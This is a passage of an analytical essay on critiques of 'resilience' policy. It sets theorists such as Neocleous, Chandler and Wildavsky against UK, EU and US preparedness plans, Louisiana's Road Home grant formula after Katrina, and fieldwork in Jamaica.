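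Evans and Reid argue that the doctrine also treats people unequally, because some can protect themselves while others have to accept their vulnerability and ask nothing of society. Under what Evans and Reid call the "lethal principle", those who fail to adapt may perish so that life in general can carry on. In *Resilient Life*, they call resilience a "neo-liberal deceit" that takes away endangered people's power to act for themselves.

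Evans and Reid attack beliefs that people do hold. The American homeland security strategy of 2007, which Walker and Cooper quote, told citizens to "accept a certain level of risk as a permanent condition". Judith Rodin, a former president of the Rockefeller Foundation, has recommended "deliberate disruptions" to encourage innovation. But the strategy's point was that complete protection is impossible, which is true. Evans and Reid are right to object only when officials normalize a preventable danger. They wrongly assume that anyone who accepts some permanent danger has given up on removing other dangers. Someone who lives in an earthquake zone, for example, can keep a torch by the bed and also campaign for stricter building codes.

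Claudia Aradau, another political theorist whom Finkenbusch discusses, argues more specifically that when officials describe disasters as surprises nobody could have known about, it becomes difficult to hold them to account for their earlier decisions. That description can be checked against the record of what the officials knew. For example, an engineer's warning to a council five years before a flood would show that the council knew of the risk.

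Evans and Reid want people to recover a belief, even a "hubristic" one, that they can secure themselves against a hostile world. Finkenbusch finds this alternative rather vague. A reviewer of *Resilient Life* for the New York Journal of Books calls its perspective "decidedly Western" even where it deals with development in poor countries, which is awkward for a book about the people most exposed to danger.

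*Resisting resilience* (Neocleous, 2013) begins with a letter to a newspaper's advice column from a woman who lives with a boyfriend who bullies her. She can't afford the fees for ending their lease, and she would lose her job if she moved back to her mother's. She feels that these practicalities might be less daunting if she could learn resilience. Neocleous notes that the US army was teaching resilience at the time, and that almost 2,000 documents on the International Monetary Fund's website mentioned it. He concludes that resilience is "by definition against resistance". In his view, resilient people may be very active, but they use their activity to fit in with capital and the state. He also fears that the state, by constantly imagining future disasters so that it can prepare for them, will take over the political imagination.

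The letter illustrates responsibilization well. The woman's obstacles are a fee and a job, and she has come to see them as a weakness in her character. But the letter does not support the claim about definition, because she wants resilience in order to leave.

Neocleous gives another example in a footnote. When fuel tanker drivers threatened to strike in April 2012, the British health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said that the country had to "build resilience in the system". The government's resilience does work against resistance here, since ministers who can do without the drivers for a month don't have to negotiate with them. But drivers with a large strike fund are resilient too, and their resilience works against the ministers. Neocleous is right about the government's side of the dispute, but resilience doesn't oppose resistance by definition.

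### Chandler and the government of complexity

David Chandler, who was launching an academic journal called *Resilience*, replied to Neocleous in *Pre-emptive strike*, published in Radical Philosophy. He asked why the language of resilience had spread so quickly over the previous decade if it only expressed neoliberalism, since neoliberalism was apparently doing very well without it. Neocleous's rejoinder doesn't answer this question and is mostly about whether critics should run a journal with that name.

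Chandler argues in *Resilience: The Governance of Complexity* (2014) that governments have changed their minds about what they can know. In Finkenbusch's reconstruction, a liberal government stands apart from society, forms a general picture of it and acts on that picture to reach its goals. A neoliberal government doubts that it can plan, but it keeps one fixed model, the efficient market, and pushes people towards it. Officials who think in terms of resilience no longer see themselves as standing apart from society. They see themselves as part of the same complex processes as everyone else, expect any general model to backfire, and try to learn from how slum dwellers or neighbourhood groups already cope. They also stop giving the market special authority, because they see it as only another result of people's everyday choices.

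This way of governing isn't simply neoliberal, but Chandler does not admire it. He thinks people can't organise to change a world that nobody can explain in general terms, so they work on themselves instead. A shopper who worries about plantation workers, for example, buys a different brand of coffee and examines her conscience. Chandler wants people to regain enough distance from the world to act on it together.

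In *Resilience beyond neoliberalism*, Mavelli notes the same division, describing international relations scholars' reactions to resilience as polarized. *The Rise of Resilience after the Financial Crises* likewise separates writers who see resilience as an extension of neoliberal governmentality from those who see it as a new "episteme", a framework that determines what counts as knowledge.

Evidence could help decide between Joseph and Chandler. If Joseph is right, programmes described in the language of complexity should still have fixed targets, market benchmarks and compliance checks. If Chandler is right, officials should prove willing to revise their goals, as well as their methods, in response to what local people do. The charge of responsibilization could be true of either kind of programme.

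### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

These critics mostly treat unpredictability as an idea that serves somebody's purposes. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky treated it as a fact, and his *Searching for Safety* (1988) makes the best case that resilience protects people. Drawing on Holling, he contrasted the strategy of *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with that of *resilience*, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them.

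An invented example shows why resilience might be safer. A town faces ten possible dangers, each of which would cost it £5m. Exactly one will strike, and nobody knows which. For £1m the town can buy either a complete defence against any one danger, or a well-equipped emergency service and a repair fund, which would halve the damage from whichever danger comes.

A single defence has a one in ten chance of being the right one, so it saves £0.5m on average, while the emergency service saves £2.5m. Buying all ten defences would cost £10m to avoid a loss of £5m. But if forecasters could correctly predict the danger more than half the time, the single defence would save more than £2.5m on average and be the better purchase. Wildavsky likewise favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger with some confidence and knew what to do about it.

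Wildavsky also thought that benefits and harms usually come from the same things. A vaccine may injure a few people and save thousands, and a regulator who forbade it until somebody proved it harmless would leave the disease to spread. People learn about both benefits and harms by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes. He argued that because wealth, skill and general knowledge help against almost any danger, a society could make itself less safe by spending too much of its wealth on precautions against dangers that never come.

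The argument depends above all on errors being survivable. If one of the ten dangers would destroy the town, nobody would be left to use the repair fund or learn from the experience, so a defence against that danger might be worth buying even if it would probably never be needed. Even a 1% chance of destruction each year leaves a town only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, however much it learns from its smaller mistakes. The same condition applies to arguments about technology, including the one that developers should learn about AI systems by deploying them.

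Besides surviving an error, people must notice it in time to correct it. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause disease, and by the time the diseases appeared, builders had put it into millions of homes. Whoever can correct the error also needs a reason to do so, and a developer may not have one if other people pay for the flood damage. Finally, the people harmed by the error need the means to recover.

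The last two conditions raise the critics' concerns again. Wildavsky accepted that the safety of a whole system may depend on some of its parts taking risks. In a society those parts are people, and the people harmed by the errors may not be the ones who benefit from the lessons.

Mckeown, Bui and Glenn (2021), in *A social theory of resilience*, offer a Marxist account of vulnerability that suggests another reply. They draw on critical realism, the view that social structures are real and have effects even when nobody can observe them directly. They object that resilience thinking does not explain what causes vulnerability, so it cannot explain why already marginalised groups suffer more than others. People can often foresee who will be hurt even when they can't foresee the shock. Whether the next disaster is a storm, a burst water main or a recession, tenants in damp basement flats will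 probably do worse than people who own houses on the hill. Unpredictable shocks therefore do not excuse a government from dealing with vulnerability that it can already see.

Wildavsky could agree with some of this, because money for those tenants would be the kind of general resource he recommended. He would probably have relied on economic growth to provide it, while Marxists would want to change who owns the flats. McKeown and colleagues also call resilience a "nihilistic" moment in the development of neoliberalism, but their point about causes does not depend on that claim.

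### Objections to the critics

A common objection is that the critics overgeneralize. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations cited by Joseph, thinks that they tie resilience to neoliberalism too readily and overlook what it could do within other ways of governing. Delf Rothe, quoted by Finkenbusch, complains that the neoliberal label obscures any findings that do not fit it. *Deconstructing ‘Resilience Talk’ in Global Governance*, for example, claims that the language of resilience "deepens global capitalism". Supporting that claim would require evidence that capitalism would have deepened less without the language, which a close reading of official documents cannot provide.

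The objection succeeds against Neocleous's claim about definition and against Evans and Reid's claim that resilience itself is a deceit. It has little force against Joseph, who describes how particular agencies reason and allows that the reasoning might be different elsewhere.

Some of the criticism also risks becoming impossible to refute. The critic sees state power when a ministry keeps control of a programme, government at a distance when it hands control to residents, and the absorption of criticism when it gives way to their protests. Joseph has written that resilience only appears to come from below and "is in reality a top-down approach", and a reader may wonder what he would accept as a genuine bottom-up approach. Critics can avoid this problem by saying in advance what would count against their charge. For responsibilization, it would be evidence that a community received the money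 and the authority along with the task, or could refuse the task without losing help it already had. If Joseph accepts a test like this, his argument is not open to the objection.

Finkenbusch makes a different objection, that resilience thinkers reject general theories of society, so critics who rely on such theories merely give them something else to reject. He argues that a critique can be effective only if it accepts some of resilience's own assumptions. He seems to confuse being right with being persuasive. If a company caused a flood, it did so whether or not the officials in charge believe in general explanations. Resilience thinkers also make general claims that researchers can check, such as that control from above tends to backfire.

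Critics of resilience also seldom say what people should do in the meantime. This is not always a fault, because a critic can identify a problem correctly without having a solution. But Neocleous also advises his readers to be against resilience, and that advice doesn't help the woman who wrote to the newspaper decide where to live. The objection doesn't apply to critics who argue only that governments should remove a danger as well as prepare people for it, because they don't ask anyone to stop preparing.

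Finkenbusch's own proposal deals with part of the problem. He draws on the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, who thought researchers should begin with the complaints people already make in everyday disputes, then help them compare their situation with other people's. Residents of one flooded valley might think they had been unlucky. If they met residents of three other flooded valleys and learned that the same developer had built above all four, they would have grounds for a general claim, and they could keep their flood barriers while they pursued it. The method works less well for people who don't think they have a complaint. The letter writer blamed herself, so somebody would have to ask her about the lease before she could compare it with anyone else's.

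## What resilience policies ask of citizens

Political theorists tend to discuss resilience policy in general, but governments set out what they want from people in particular documents. Readers can compare these documents by asking three questions. Whom does the government ask to act? What money and legal powers do those people get? Does the policy address the cause of the harm, or only the harm itself? The answers differ between Britain, the European Union and the United States, and Britain's changed between 2011 and 2025.

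### Britain in 2011

The Cabinet Office published its *Strategic National Framework on Community Resilience* in March 2011, at the height of the Big Society, but the framework's central idea predates that programme. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *Community Resilience Stakeholder Consultation Outputs* (2009) took its definition of community resilience from the National Security Strategy of March 2008, when Labour was in power. Under that definition, people use locally available skills and supplies to look after themselves, and what they do "complements" the work of the emergency services. The government changed after the consultation on the draft framework began. According to the UK Government's *Community Resilience Programme* (2011), the new ministers added the Big Society agenda and clarified what the government would contribute.

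The word "complements" counts against the charge that ministers were handing over the state's job, since volunteers who complement a fire brigade don't replace it. But the government offered them little help. Alongside the framework, officials put out for consultation a household leaflet, a guide for communities and a template for a community emergency plan. None of these would have given a village a pump or the authority to close a road. The definition also covers only what neighbours do once an emergency such as a flood has begun, and gives them no reason to ask what caused it.

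At least one advocate of a different economy did welcome the framework. *Community resilience, Transition, and why government thinking needs both* (2011), an essay from the Transition movement, called it "a fascinating document" and noted that it was the first official document on community resilience to mention the movement.

### Britain in 2025

The UK Government's (2025) Resilience Action Plan, published in July, is a much larger document. It defines resilience more broadly, to include anticipating and preventing emergencies as well as recovering from them, so some of what it calls resilience is what this report calls prevention.

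Ministers want households to keep basics such as bottled water and a torch, and to look out for vulnerable neighbours. They call for a "profound cultural and behavioural shift", and suggest that in a crisis "the most impactful mitigations might be the actions others take for themselves". This is close to what critics expect of a resilience policy. But ministers ask people to prepare only "if they are able to do so", and the stated purpose is to free urgent help for those who need it most.

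The government promised most of the money to infrastructure: £4.2bn over three years for flood and coastal defences in England, more than £1bn for biosecurity laboratories and £370m for secure telecommunications. It is hard to describe this as the state withdrawing from protecting people. Spending is much lower where the plan relies on local bodies and households. Local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and other bodies in each police area, had told ministers that their funding was fragmented, short-term and too small. Five of them shared £2.55m for a year of pilot schemes, and the government promised the rest a review of the funding. Households got information and emergency alerts, but no money.

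The government also kept formal responsibility for preparedness. The public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended an independent statutory body to assess how prepared the country was. Ministers offered panels of outside experts instead, arguing that they could not outsource responsibility for their own plans. A critic may suspect that they wanted to avoid scrutiny, but they did not deny that preparedness was their job.

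The plan identifies climate change as a "chronic risk" that makes floods and wildfires more frequent and severe. It puts 6.3 million English properties in areas at risk of flooding, a number that could reach 8 million by mid-century. Yet it includes no measures to cut emissions and doesn't mention developers who build on flood plains. Britain deals with both through other laws, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the plan neglects causes. A passage on vulnerable people is stronger evidence. It gives the example of somebody whose flat would become extremely hot in a long heatwave, and promises guidance to help departments identify such people. It doesn't mention the landlord or the building, and so treats the hot flat as part of the tenant's vulnerability, which is a small case of normalization.

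The government was also much more willing to ask things of households than of some companies. It admitted that it had few legal means to intervene quickly when a company's behaviour might cause an emergency, but promised only to consider whether it needed more. It was tougher elsewhere, where it planned a law on the cyber security of critical services and intended to bring the financial sector's most important outside suppliers under the regulators' oversight.

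A year later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported on progress. The 2025 plan had proposed consulting on a stronger legal duty for emergency responders to work with voluntary groups. After the consultation, ministers decided to analyse the responses further and consider options that would not need a law. They also offered civil society organisations in England up to £2.5m between October 2026 and March 2029, about £1m a year. The government thus confirmed the voluntary sector's role but offered little money to support it and, so far, has placed no new legal duty on responders.

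### The European Union and the United States

In its summary of the Preparedness Union Strategy, the European Commission undertook to "develop guidelines to reach a population self-sufficiency of minimum 72 hours". This was milder than news reports in March 2025, which gave the impression that the European Union had told its citizens to hoard food. The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025) quotes a commissioner explaining that the proposal was a recommendation to member states, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission was urging governments to ensure that citizens had an emergency kit.

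The Commission addressed its recommendation to member states, so whether it makes individuals answerable for the risk depends on how each country carries it out. Under the recommendation, a government could post a kit to every home, or it could print a leaflet and leave people to buy their own. The Commission presented the strategy as a response to threats including wars, cyber attacks, foreign interference and climate change. Neither households nor small member states can do much about most of these.

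The American document goes further in shifting responsibility. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which President Trump signed on 18 March, declares that preparedness works best when it is managed at the "State, local, and even individual levels", with the federal government in support. The word "even" suggests that Trump knew it was unusual to include individuals. The National League of Cities' *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) interprets the order as placing primary responsibility at these levels and moving federal agencies from managing preparedness to supporting it. One section of the order is titled "Updating Federal Policy to Save Lives and End the Subsidization of Mismanagement", which implies that federal money has been rewarding mismanagement by others.

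Only Congress can appropriate money, so the executive order couldn't fund what it asked for. A few weeks later, the administration tried to end BRIC, a programme of federal grants for local disaster protection. A defender of the order could reply that American states already led most disaster responses and can raise taxes. This is a reasonable answer about the states, but it doesn't cover individuals, who can't raise taxes.

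| Document | Who should act | What they get | Treatment of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK framework, 2011 | Communities and individuals, alongside the emergency services | Guidance and a template for a plan | Outside the definition |
| UK action plan, 2025 | All levels of government, businesses, charities and households | Large sums for state programmes, small sums for local pilots, information for households | Climate change, but not emissions cuts or building on flood plains |
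| EU strategy, 2025 | Member states, and households through them | Guidelines | War, cyber attacks and climate change, among others |
| US order, 2025 | States, local governments and individuals | A promise of federal support | "Cyber attacks and weather events", in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) |

### Why three days of water can be good advice

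Defenders of these policies reply that after a storm or a cyber attack, help can't reach everyone at once, however generous the state is, and people with water and a torch will be better off. The British deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden also argued, when he launched an earlier campaign, that each person who prepares lets the government focus on those who haven't (Ward, 2024, *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile three days worth of emergency*).

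In a hypothetical storm, 10,000 homes lose power and water for three days, and crews can visit 1,000 homes a day. Somebody is frail or ill in 2,000 of the homes, but the crews don't know which ones. If nobody has supplies and every household calls for help, the crews reach 3,000 homes before the power returns, and on average only 600 of those have somebody frail or ill. If the 8,000 households with nobody frail or ill have supplies and don't call, the crews can reach the other 2,000 by the end of the second day.

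This large benefit goes to the people who are worst off. But suppose the government notices how well everyone is coping and cuts the crews to 200 visits a day. Over three days they reach 600 frail people, the same number as when nobody had prepared. The 8,000 households are still more comfortable than they would have been, but frail people no longer benefit, and the government saves money instead.

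A list of which homes to visit would also help the crews. With one, they could reach the 2,000 in two days even if nobody had stored anything, though most of the other households would be miserable. Britain has such a list, the Priority Services Register, which tells utility companies which customers may need extra help. According to NDTV Profit's *UK Preparing For Emergency?*, the government encouraged people to join the register as part of "Be Ready", the household campaign it launched in October 2026.

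### A test of duties and means

Advice of this kind can become responsibilization when the people who take on a duty lack the means to carry it out, or when the state's duties shrink as theirs grow.

"Means" should cover what people already have as well as what the government gives them. A homeowner with a garage and a good salary doesn't need a grant to buy bottled water. The "Be Ready" checklist recommends three litres per person per day, so a family of four needs 36 litres for three days. That much water weighs 36 kilograms and is much harder to carry and store in a single room on the fourth floor than in a house. Fakti.bg's *Britons urged to stock up on food, radios amid cyberattacks* reports the security minister's advice that people could build up supplies gradually and that some steps cost nothing. This advice helps families who are temporarily short of money, but not those who are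 always short of money or space.

The second question is about duties. Garland's work on crime policy showed that budgets are only a rough guide to these, so it is better to ask what officials must still do and who can hold them to it. If a government asks households to store water and also relaxes the water company's duty to restore the supply, its own duties and the company's have shrunk, however much it spends.

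A government is holding people answerable for not preparing if its officials help them last, or lecture them instead of helping them. Under Dowden's argument, officials would help them first.

By this test, the British household campaign is mostly advice. It imposes no penalty, and the government has kept its main duties and paid for flood defences. The exceptions are cases where the state seems to have neglected its own part. Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* set the campaign beside a National Audit Office report, which found that the environment department had not done enough in recent years to strengthen food supply chains. The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026) pointed out that Britain hadn't built a reservoir since 1992, although hotter summers and planned data centres are increasing demand for water. The neglect came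 before the campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it. But nine litres of stored water will only get somebody through a short interruption such as a burst main, and ministers would deserve criticism if they offered it as an answer to years of drought.

The American order does worse on the second question because its declared purpose is to reduce the federal role. Its result on the first depends on whether the federal government sends money along with the task. The European strategy can't be judged until the member states have acted on it.

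### How far the neoliberal reading travels

Joseph, in *Varieties of Resilience* (2018), compared Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the European Union in fields including counterterrorism, civil protection and intervention abroad. He argued that resilience became prominent because it suited a particularly "Anglo-Saxon" and neoliberal approach to governing. The neoliberal reading therefore fits Britain and the United States better than France or Germany. Many critics generalise from British documents, and their conclusions may not apply to other countries.

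The Commission's inspiration for the 72-hour kit came partly from Germany and the Nordic countries, which have some of the most extensive welfare states in the world, even though the kit looks like a typical piece of neoliberal self-reliance. Sweden's "Total Defence" programme goes beyond household supplies and expects the population to mobilise and help deal with the crisis itself. How much a government asks of its citizens is therefore a poor measure of how neoliberal it is, and what it does for them in return matters more.

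Britain and the United States differ from France and Germany in many ways besides their attachment to markets, and Joseph's comparison has too few cases to show which difference explains the popularity of resilience.

### Counting what plans contain

Close reading leaves much to the reader's judgement, and critics looking for a sentence that supports their criticism will usually find one. Content analysis is meant to reduce this problem by having researchers write down in advance what they will look for, apply the same rules to every document in a sample and count the results.

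Several such studies examine the plans of 100 Resilient Cities, a Rockefeller Foundation programme in which each member city wrote a resilience strategy. *Building inclusive resilience* (Fitzgibbons, 2019) tested the common claim that resilience is inherently conservative and neglects social justice. The work included scoring 31 of the strategies against criteria for justice and equity, and checking whether different readers gave the same scores.

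Planning researchers divide equity in resilience plans into three kinds. Distributional equity concerns who gets the benefits, such as which streets a flood wall protects. Recognitional equity concerns whether a plan accounts for groups that start from a worse position or have different needs. Procedural equity concerns who takes part in the decisions. The distinction is useful because a city can do well on one and badly on another. It might build the wall in its poorest district without consulting the residents, or hold many public meetings and then protect mainly wealthy areas.

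Studies of the programme have found differences between cities, and a gap between some plans and the hopes for equity that came with them. This variation counts against some critics' claim that resilience is conservative by nature, since all the plans should then be conservative. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that resilience plans usually neglect justice, which would have to be tested on a representative sample. The programme's cities are not representative because they were selected for already doing innovative work, according to a comparison of resilience and climate adaptation plans published on The Nature of Cities. Their plans may well be better than average.

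The same comparison scored how well cities had provided for carrying out and monitoring their plans, and both kinds of plan did badly. This matters for the test of duties and means because a city whose plan is vague about implementation may promise fairness without committing anyone to pay for it. A researcher who counts mentions of equity would still give the city credit for the promise.

### From the plan to the street

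A plan can't show what people did in response to it. Later documents help a little. The British progress report, for example, shows what became of the proposed duty to work with voluntary groups. But progress reports mostly list what officials produced, such as guidance, meetings and training courses. The Cabinet Office reported that it had trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, which is little evidence that they would manage a crisis better.

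The government's research for "Be Ready", a survey of 10,791 people, found that only 13% felt prepared for an emergency that cut them off from essential services, although 53% owned a suitable torch and 23% an FM radio. It also found that 84% wanted more information from the government. That is evidence against the view that ministers are forcing preparedness on an unwilling public, though people can want information without agreeing to be responsible. The survey can't show what the earlier campaign achieved, because the poll published when Dowden launched that campaign in May 2024 measured something different. It found that more than 40% of people lacked three days' food and water, which is a separate question from whether they felt prepared.

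These figures don't show whether people with supplies fared better in the storms of January 2026, or whether crews reached frail people sooner because their neighbours had supplies. A researcher would have to compare homes with and without supplies in the affected places and ask the crews where they went first.

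## Field studies of communities told to be resilient

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina's storm surge overwhelmed the levees of New Orleans and flooded most of the city. Politicians and journalists praised the residents for their resilience, and did the same for people on the coast after the BP oil spill of 2010. The Louisiana Justice Institute, headed by the civil rights lawyer Tracie Washington, eventually put up flyers in New Orleans that read "Stop calling me resilient". The magazine Esse has published a 2015 photograph of one. Black Agenda Report quotes Washington as saying on Al Jazeera that whenever people call her resilient, "that means you can do something else to me".

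Washington objects partly to treating such harm as normal. Shelterforce's *#180 Fall 2015 — Resiliency* (2015) blames the exceptional damage in the Lower Ninth Ward on poorly built levees, so at least some of the harm was avoidable. She also predicted that praising people for surviving one injury makes it easier to inflict the next. That is hard to test, because nobody knows what officials would have done if they had praised the residents less. But researchers and journalists have recorded in detail what happened to the residents afterwards.

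### Contracts, schools and housing

In *Resilience and the Neoliberal Project* (2015), the sociologist Kathleen Tierney compares the promises of American resilience policy with the recovery of New Orleans, using research by Vincanne Adams and Kevin Gotham to describe the recovery. She argues that the idea of resilience is very compatible with handing the government's work to private companies, and that the most vulnerable people in New Orleans suffered when this happened. She does not dismiss the idea, since some neighbourhoods do cope with disasters better than others.

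Large companies such as Bechtel and Fluor received billions of dollars in relief contracts without having to compete for them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had so many contracts to award that it hired one firm to choose others. But survivors had to prove with extensive paperwork that they qualified for help, and one housing programme photographed and fingerprinted applicants to prevent fraud. In Tierney's view, this treated survivors as customers who had to earn assistance by persevering. Some gave up, and if officials then blamed them for not completing the paperwork, this is a clear case of responsibilization.

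Officials also fired school employees, got rid of the teachers' unions and turned nearly every school into a charter school, which is publicly funded but independently run. Supporters said results were improving. Tierney replied that extra federal money and charitable donations might explain any improvement, and that little good research on the question existed when she wrote. Many parents liked the changes but complained that they had too little choice of school.

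The authorities demolished public housing, while universities and charities "adopted" particular neighbourhoods. For two months the federal government suspended the law requiring its contractors to pay prevailing wages.

The harm here came from change, as in Walker and Cooper's account of the city. A tenant whose building the authorities had demolished might have welcomed a return to the status quo. Tierney objects to who ran the recovery and for whose benefit.

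Tierney goes too far when she concludes that vigorous state action was "impossible" in a neoliberal era. Louisiana used federal money to run Road Home, which eventually cost about $10bn and which ProPublica calls the largest rebuilding programme in American history. The state was still helping homeowners, and much of the unfairness came from how it divided the money.

### The Road Home formula

Road Home gave grants to homeowners whose insurance did not cover their repairs. ProPublica's *Why Louisiana Road Home Program Based Grants on Home Values* explains that officials started with the home's pre-storm value or the cost of repairs, whichever was lower. They then subtracted any insurance or FEMA payments the owner had received, and a penalty if the owner had no insurance. The maximum grant was $150,000.

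Suppose two houses in different neighbourhoods have the same design and the same flood damage, and neither owner received anything from FEMA. Before the storm, buyers would have paid, to use invented figures, $200,000 for one and $80,000 for the other.

| | House in the expensive area | House in the cheap area |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the storm | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of repair | $140,000 | $140,000 |
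| Insurance payment | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Road Home grant | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Left for the owner to find | $0 | $60,000 |

Better insurance wouldn't have helped the second owner much. A $40,000 insurance payment would have cut her grant to $40,000, and she would still have been $60,000 short. Unless the penalty or the $150,000 maximum applied, owners whose repairs cost more than their home was worth were short by the difference, and other owners had no shortfall.

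The formula could even make inequality worse. Before the storm, the first house was worth $120,000 more than the second. If the second owner borrows $60,000 to finish her repairs and prices return to their old level, she has an $80,000 house and a $60,000 debt. The first owner has a $200,000 house and no new debt, so the difference in their wealth has grown to $180,000.

ProPublica describes two households in much this position. Rita Legrand lived in Lakeview, an almost entirely white neighbourhood. Her home was worth $320,000 and needed $188,000 of repairs, which her insurance and a $135,000 grant covered in full. She had rebuilt it by April 2007. Cynthia and Charles Heisser lived in Gentilly Woods, which was more than two-thirds Black, and their home needed $190,000 of repairs. Officials valued it at $83,000, subtracted $50,500 for insurance and FEMA aid, and offered them about $32,000.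 The Heissers appealed, and a higher valuation raised their grant to about $83,500, but they did not move back in until 2018, after a charity helped them finish the work. Shelterforce reports that a family in the Lower Ninth Ward needed $199,461 for repairs and that Road Home offered them $62,000, the value of their house.

Officials adopted the rule because they didn't want taxpayers to spend $200,000 repairing a house that would sell for $60,000, or to leave anyone better off than before the storm. But the flood had made housing scarce, so an owner often couldn't use the value of her old home to buy a similar one nearby, and owners who sold to the state and left Louisiana forfeited 40% of their home's value. The rule made much less sense in a programme meant to get people back into their homes than it would have in one meant to compensate them for a lost asset.

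### The lawsuit and the later count

The Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center found two almost identical brick houses, each with four bedrooms, six feet of floodwater and more than $200,000 of damage. The owner in a white neighbourhood got $150,000, and the owner in a Black neighbourhood got $90,000. *Katrina Pain Index 2010 New Orleans Five Years Later* (Quigley, 2010) reports that the centre sued state and federal agencies in 2008 and that grants fell about $35,000 short on average. The homeowners' lawyers used census data indicating that about 93% of Black-owned homes in New Orleans were worth less than $150,000, compared with 55% of white-owned homes.

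A federal judge sided with the homeowners in 2010, writing in a preliminary ruling that the government had "offered no legitimate reason" for using home values. An appeals court overturned his decision the next year. The state had introduced a second grant for less affluent owners in 2007 and removed its $50,000 limit after the lawsuit began. The appeals court thought this had eliminated any gap for Black families.

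Three months later, the two sides settled for $62m. Common Dreams (2011) reported that the money would go to thousands of homeowners, but ProPublica found that fewer than 500 received any. The state itself estimated that using home values had cost 25,000 New Orleans homeowners $1.2bn, about 19 times the settlement.

In December 2022, ProPublica and two local news organisations published an analysis of 91,771 Road Home grants. In the poorest parts of New Orleans, where the median income was $15,000 or less, owners had to cover 30% of their rebuilding costs themselves after all grants, FEMA aid and insurance, compared with 20% in areas where the median income was above $75,000. Covering the shortfall would have taken more than 43 months' average pay in the poorest areas and less than eight months' in the richest.

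In poorer, mostly non-white areas, the second grant raised the share of damage that grants and insurance covered from about 51% to about 70%. The average grant to a Black homeowner in Louisiana was slightly larger than the average overall. This doesn't contradict the complaint, because a larger grant can still pay for a smaller share of the repairs. The journalists had census figures for each area, not the income or race of each applicant, so they could not tell how poor families in rich areas fared.

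The formula also harmed white homeowners. ProPublica's *Why Half of St. Bernard Parish Left After Hurricane Katrina* reports that in the parish, which was mostly white and working-class, grants, insurance and FEMA aid did not fully cover the damage for more than 76% of homeowners, the highest share in the state. Although the formula did not include race or income, it relied on house prices, which reflected both.

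Road Home also offered grants to raise houses above future floodwater, a programme more obviously about resilience. In 2008 a homeowner named Matthews was offered $30,000 to raise her home, which was still unliveable, and she said a Road Home representative told her she could spend the money on repairs. More than a decade later the state wanted it back. ProPublica reports that Louisiana sued about 3,500 people, roughly one in nine of those who had received such grants, for failing to raise their homes. If Matthews's account is right, her case is an example of responsibilization enforced through the courts, because the state held her answerable for protecting her house from future floods when she could not yet afford to repair it.

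### Whether resilience was to blame

The formula came out of a negotiation over money and had little to do with resilience. In January 2006, three members of the Louisiana Recovery Authority, the state body in charge of rebuilding, visited President Bush's coordinator for the region, Don Powell, at his home in Texas to seek more funding. The authority thought it needed at least $14bn to start a housing programme, but Congress had given the state $6.2bn for its whole recovery. Federal leaders worried about the cost and about corruption in Louisiana. According to ProPublica's account of the negotiations, somebody suggested limiting grants to the value of each home, though nobody remembers who. The state got another $4.2bn. Powell recalled no discussion of whether the limit would affect people unequally.

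Budgets and mistrust explain the formula well enough without a theory of resilience. Tierney's chronology supports this, since the 100 Resilient Cities programme, which New Orleans joined, did not begin until 2013. The evidence from New Orleans doesn't show that praise for residents' resilience made it easier for officials to ignore their complaints, though it might have.

Case studies can establish that a mechanism exists, but they are much worse at showing how common it is. Anyone can read the Road Home rule, work out the Heissers' first grant from it and check that the pattern holds across tens of thousands of others. However, the federal government had rarely, if ever, allowed states to calculate rebuilding aid from home values before Katrina, and it banned the practice after the settlement. Road Home therefore proves that a recovery programme can deepen inequality by basing aid on home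 values, but it may be a poor guide to other programmes. National figures on aid and wealth are better evidence for those. The ban also shows that a government in a supposedly neoliberal era could correct its mistake, though too late for most of the people it had harmed.

*Underwater* (2015), a thesis on the Brooklyn neighbourhood of Canarsie after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, found that resilience programmes made basement rentals ineligible for recovery funding. One argument for the rule is that people can drown in flooded basements. But it left owners who depended on the rent to manage without help, and the thesis describes practices that emerged in Canarsie, which it calls "counter-resilient".

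### Lessons in disaster management in Jamaica

The geographer Kevin Grove studied resilience from inside a government agency, Jamaica's Office of Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Management (ODPEM). With Canadian aid, ODPEM ran a project to help communities prepare for disasters. *CIDA Project Building Community Resilience* (ODPEM, 2019) lists aims that include training vulnerable communities and having them develop their own emergency plans. In *Seeing Resilience Like a State*, Grove describes how, as part of his research, he helped the agency carry out the project in Trinityville, a group of villages below the Blue Mountains.

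He and the staff walked through the villages asking people about past disasters. Residents showed them a house under a landslide, and the foundation of another that a flood had carried away with a church deacon inside. Two neighbours had competed to build the bigger house beside the river until the water undermined one of the houses. The staff took such stories as evidence of dangerous habits, and taught people not to build too close to the river or drop litter in the gullies, where it blocked the water. They also collected local knowledge. Many residents said that the leaves of the trumpet tree turn upright when a storm is coming, and the agency wanted its plan to combine such knowledge with technical advice.

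Then the staff asked who had first-aid training, who owned a chainsaw to clear the roads, and which shopkeepers could offer credit until relief arrived. Grove argues that the aim was a community that could get through a disaster without the state having to intervene. The questions seem sensible to medical and rescue workers anywhere, because a neighbour with a chainsaw will usually arrive before the government does. Whether they amount to responsibilization depends on what the agency would do once the road was open, and Grove doesn't follow the villages through a later storm.

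The residents had their own priorities. When Grove's team asked them to rate the many development agencies that had worked there, they always gave the highest marks to those that provided something useful, such as chickens, without requiring them to attend classes. While the crew was filming a community leader about floods, he began to argue that the state should let people dredge the river and sell the stone, because they were suffering and needed the income. A project officer said they would have to cut that part because dredging would increase the risk of flooding.

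Grove agrees that it would have, so the agency had a good reason to reject the proposal. But it had no such reason to leave out the complaint behind it, that people were too poor. The film is a small example of the filtering Grove described in his later book, by which a disaster plan could include the leaves of a tree but not a demand for a living.

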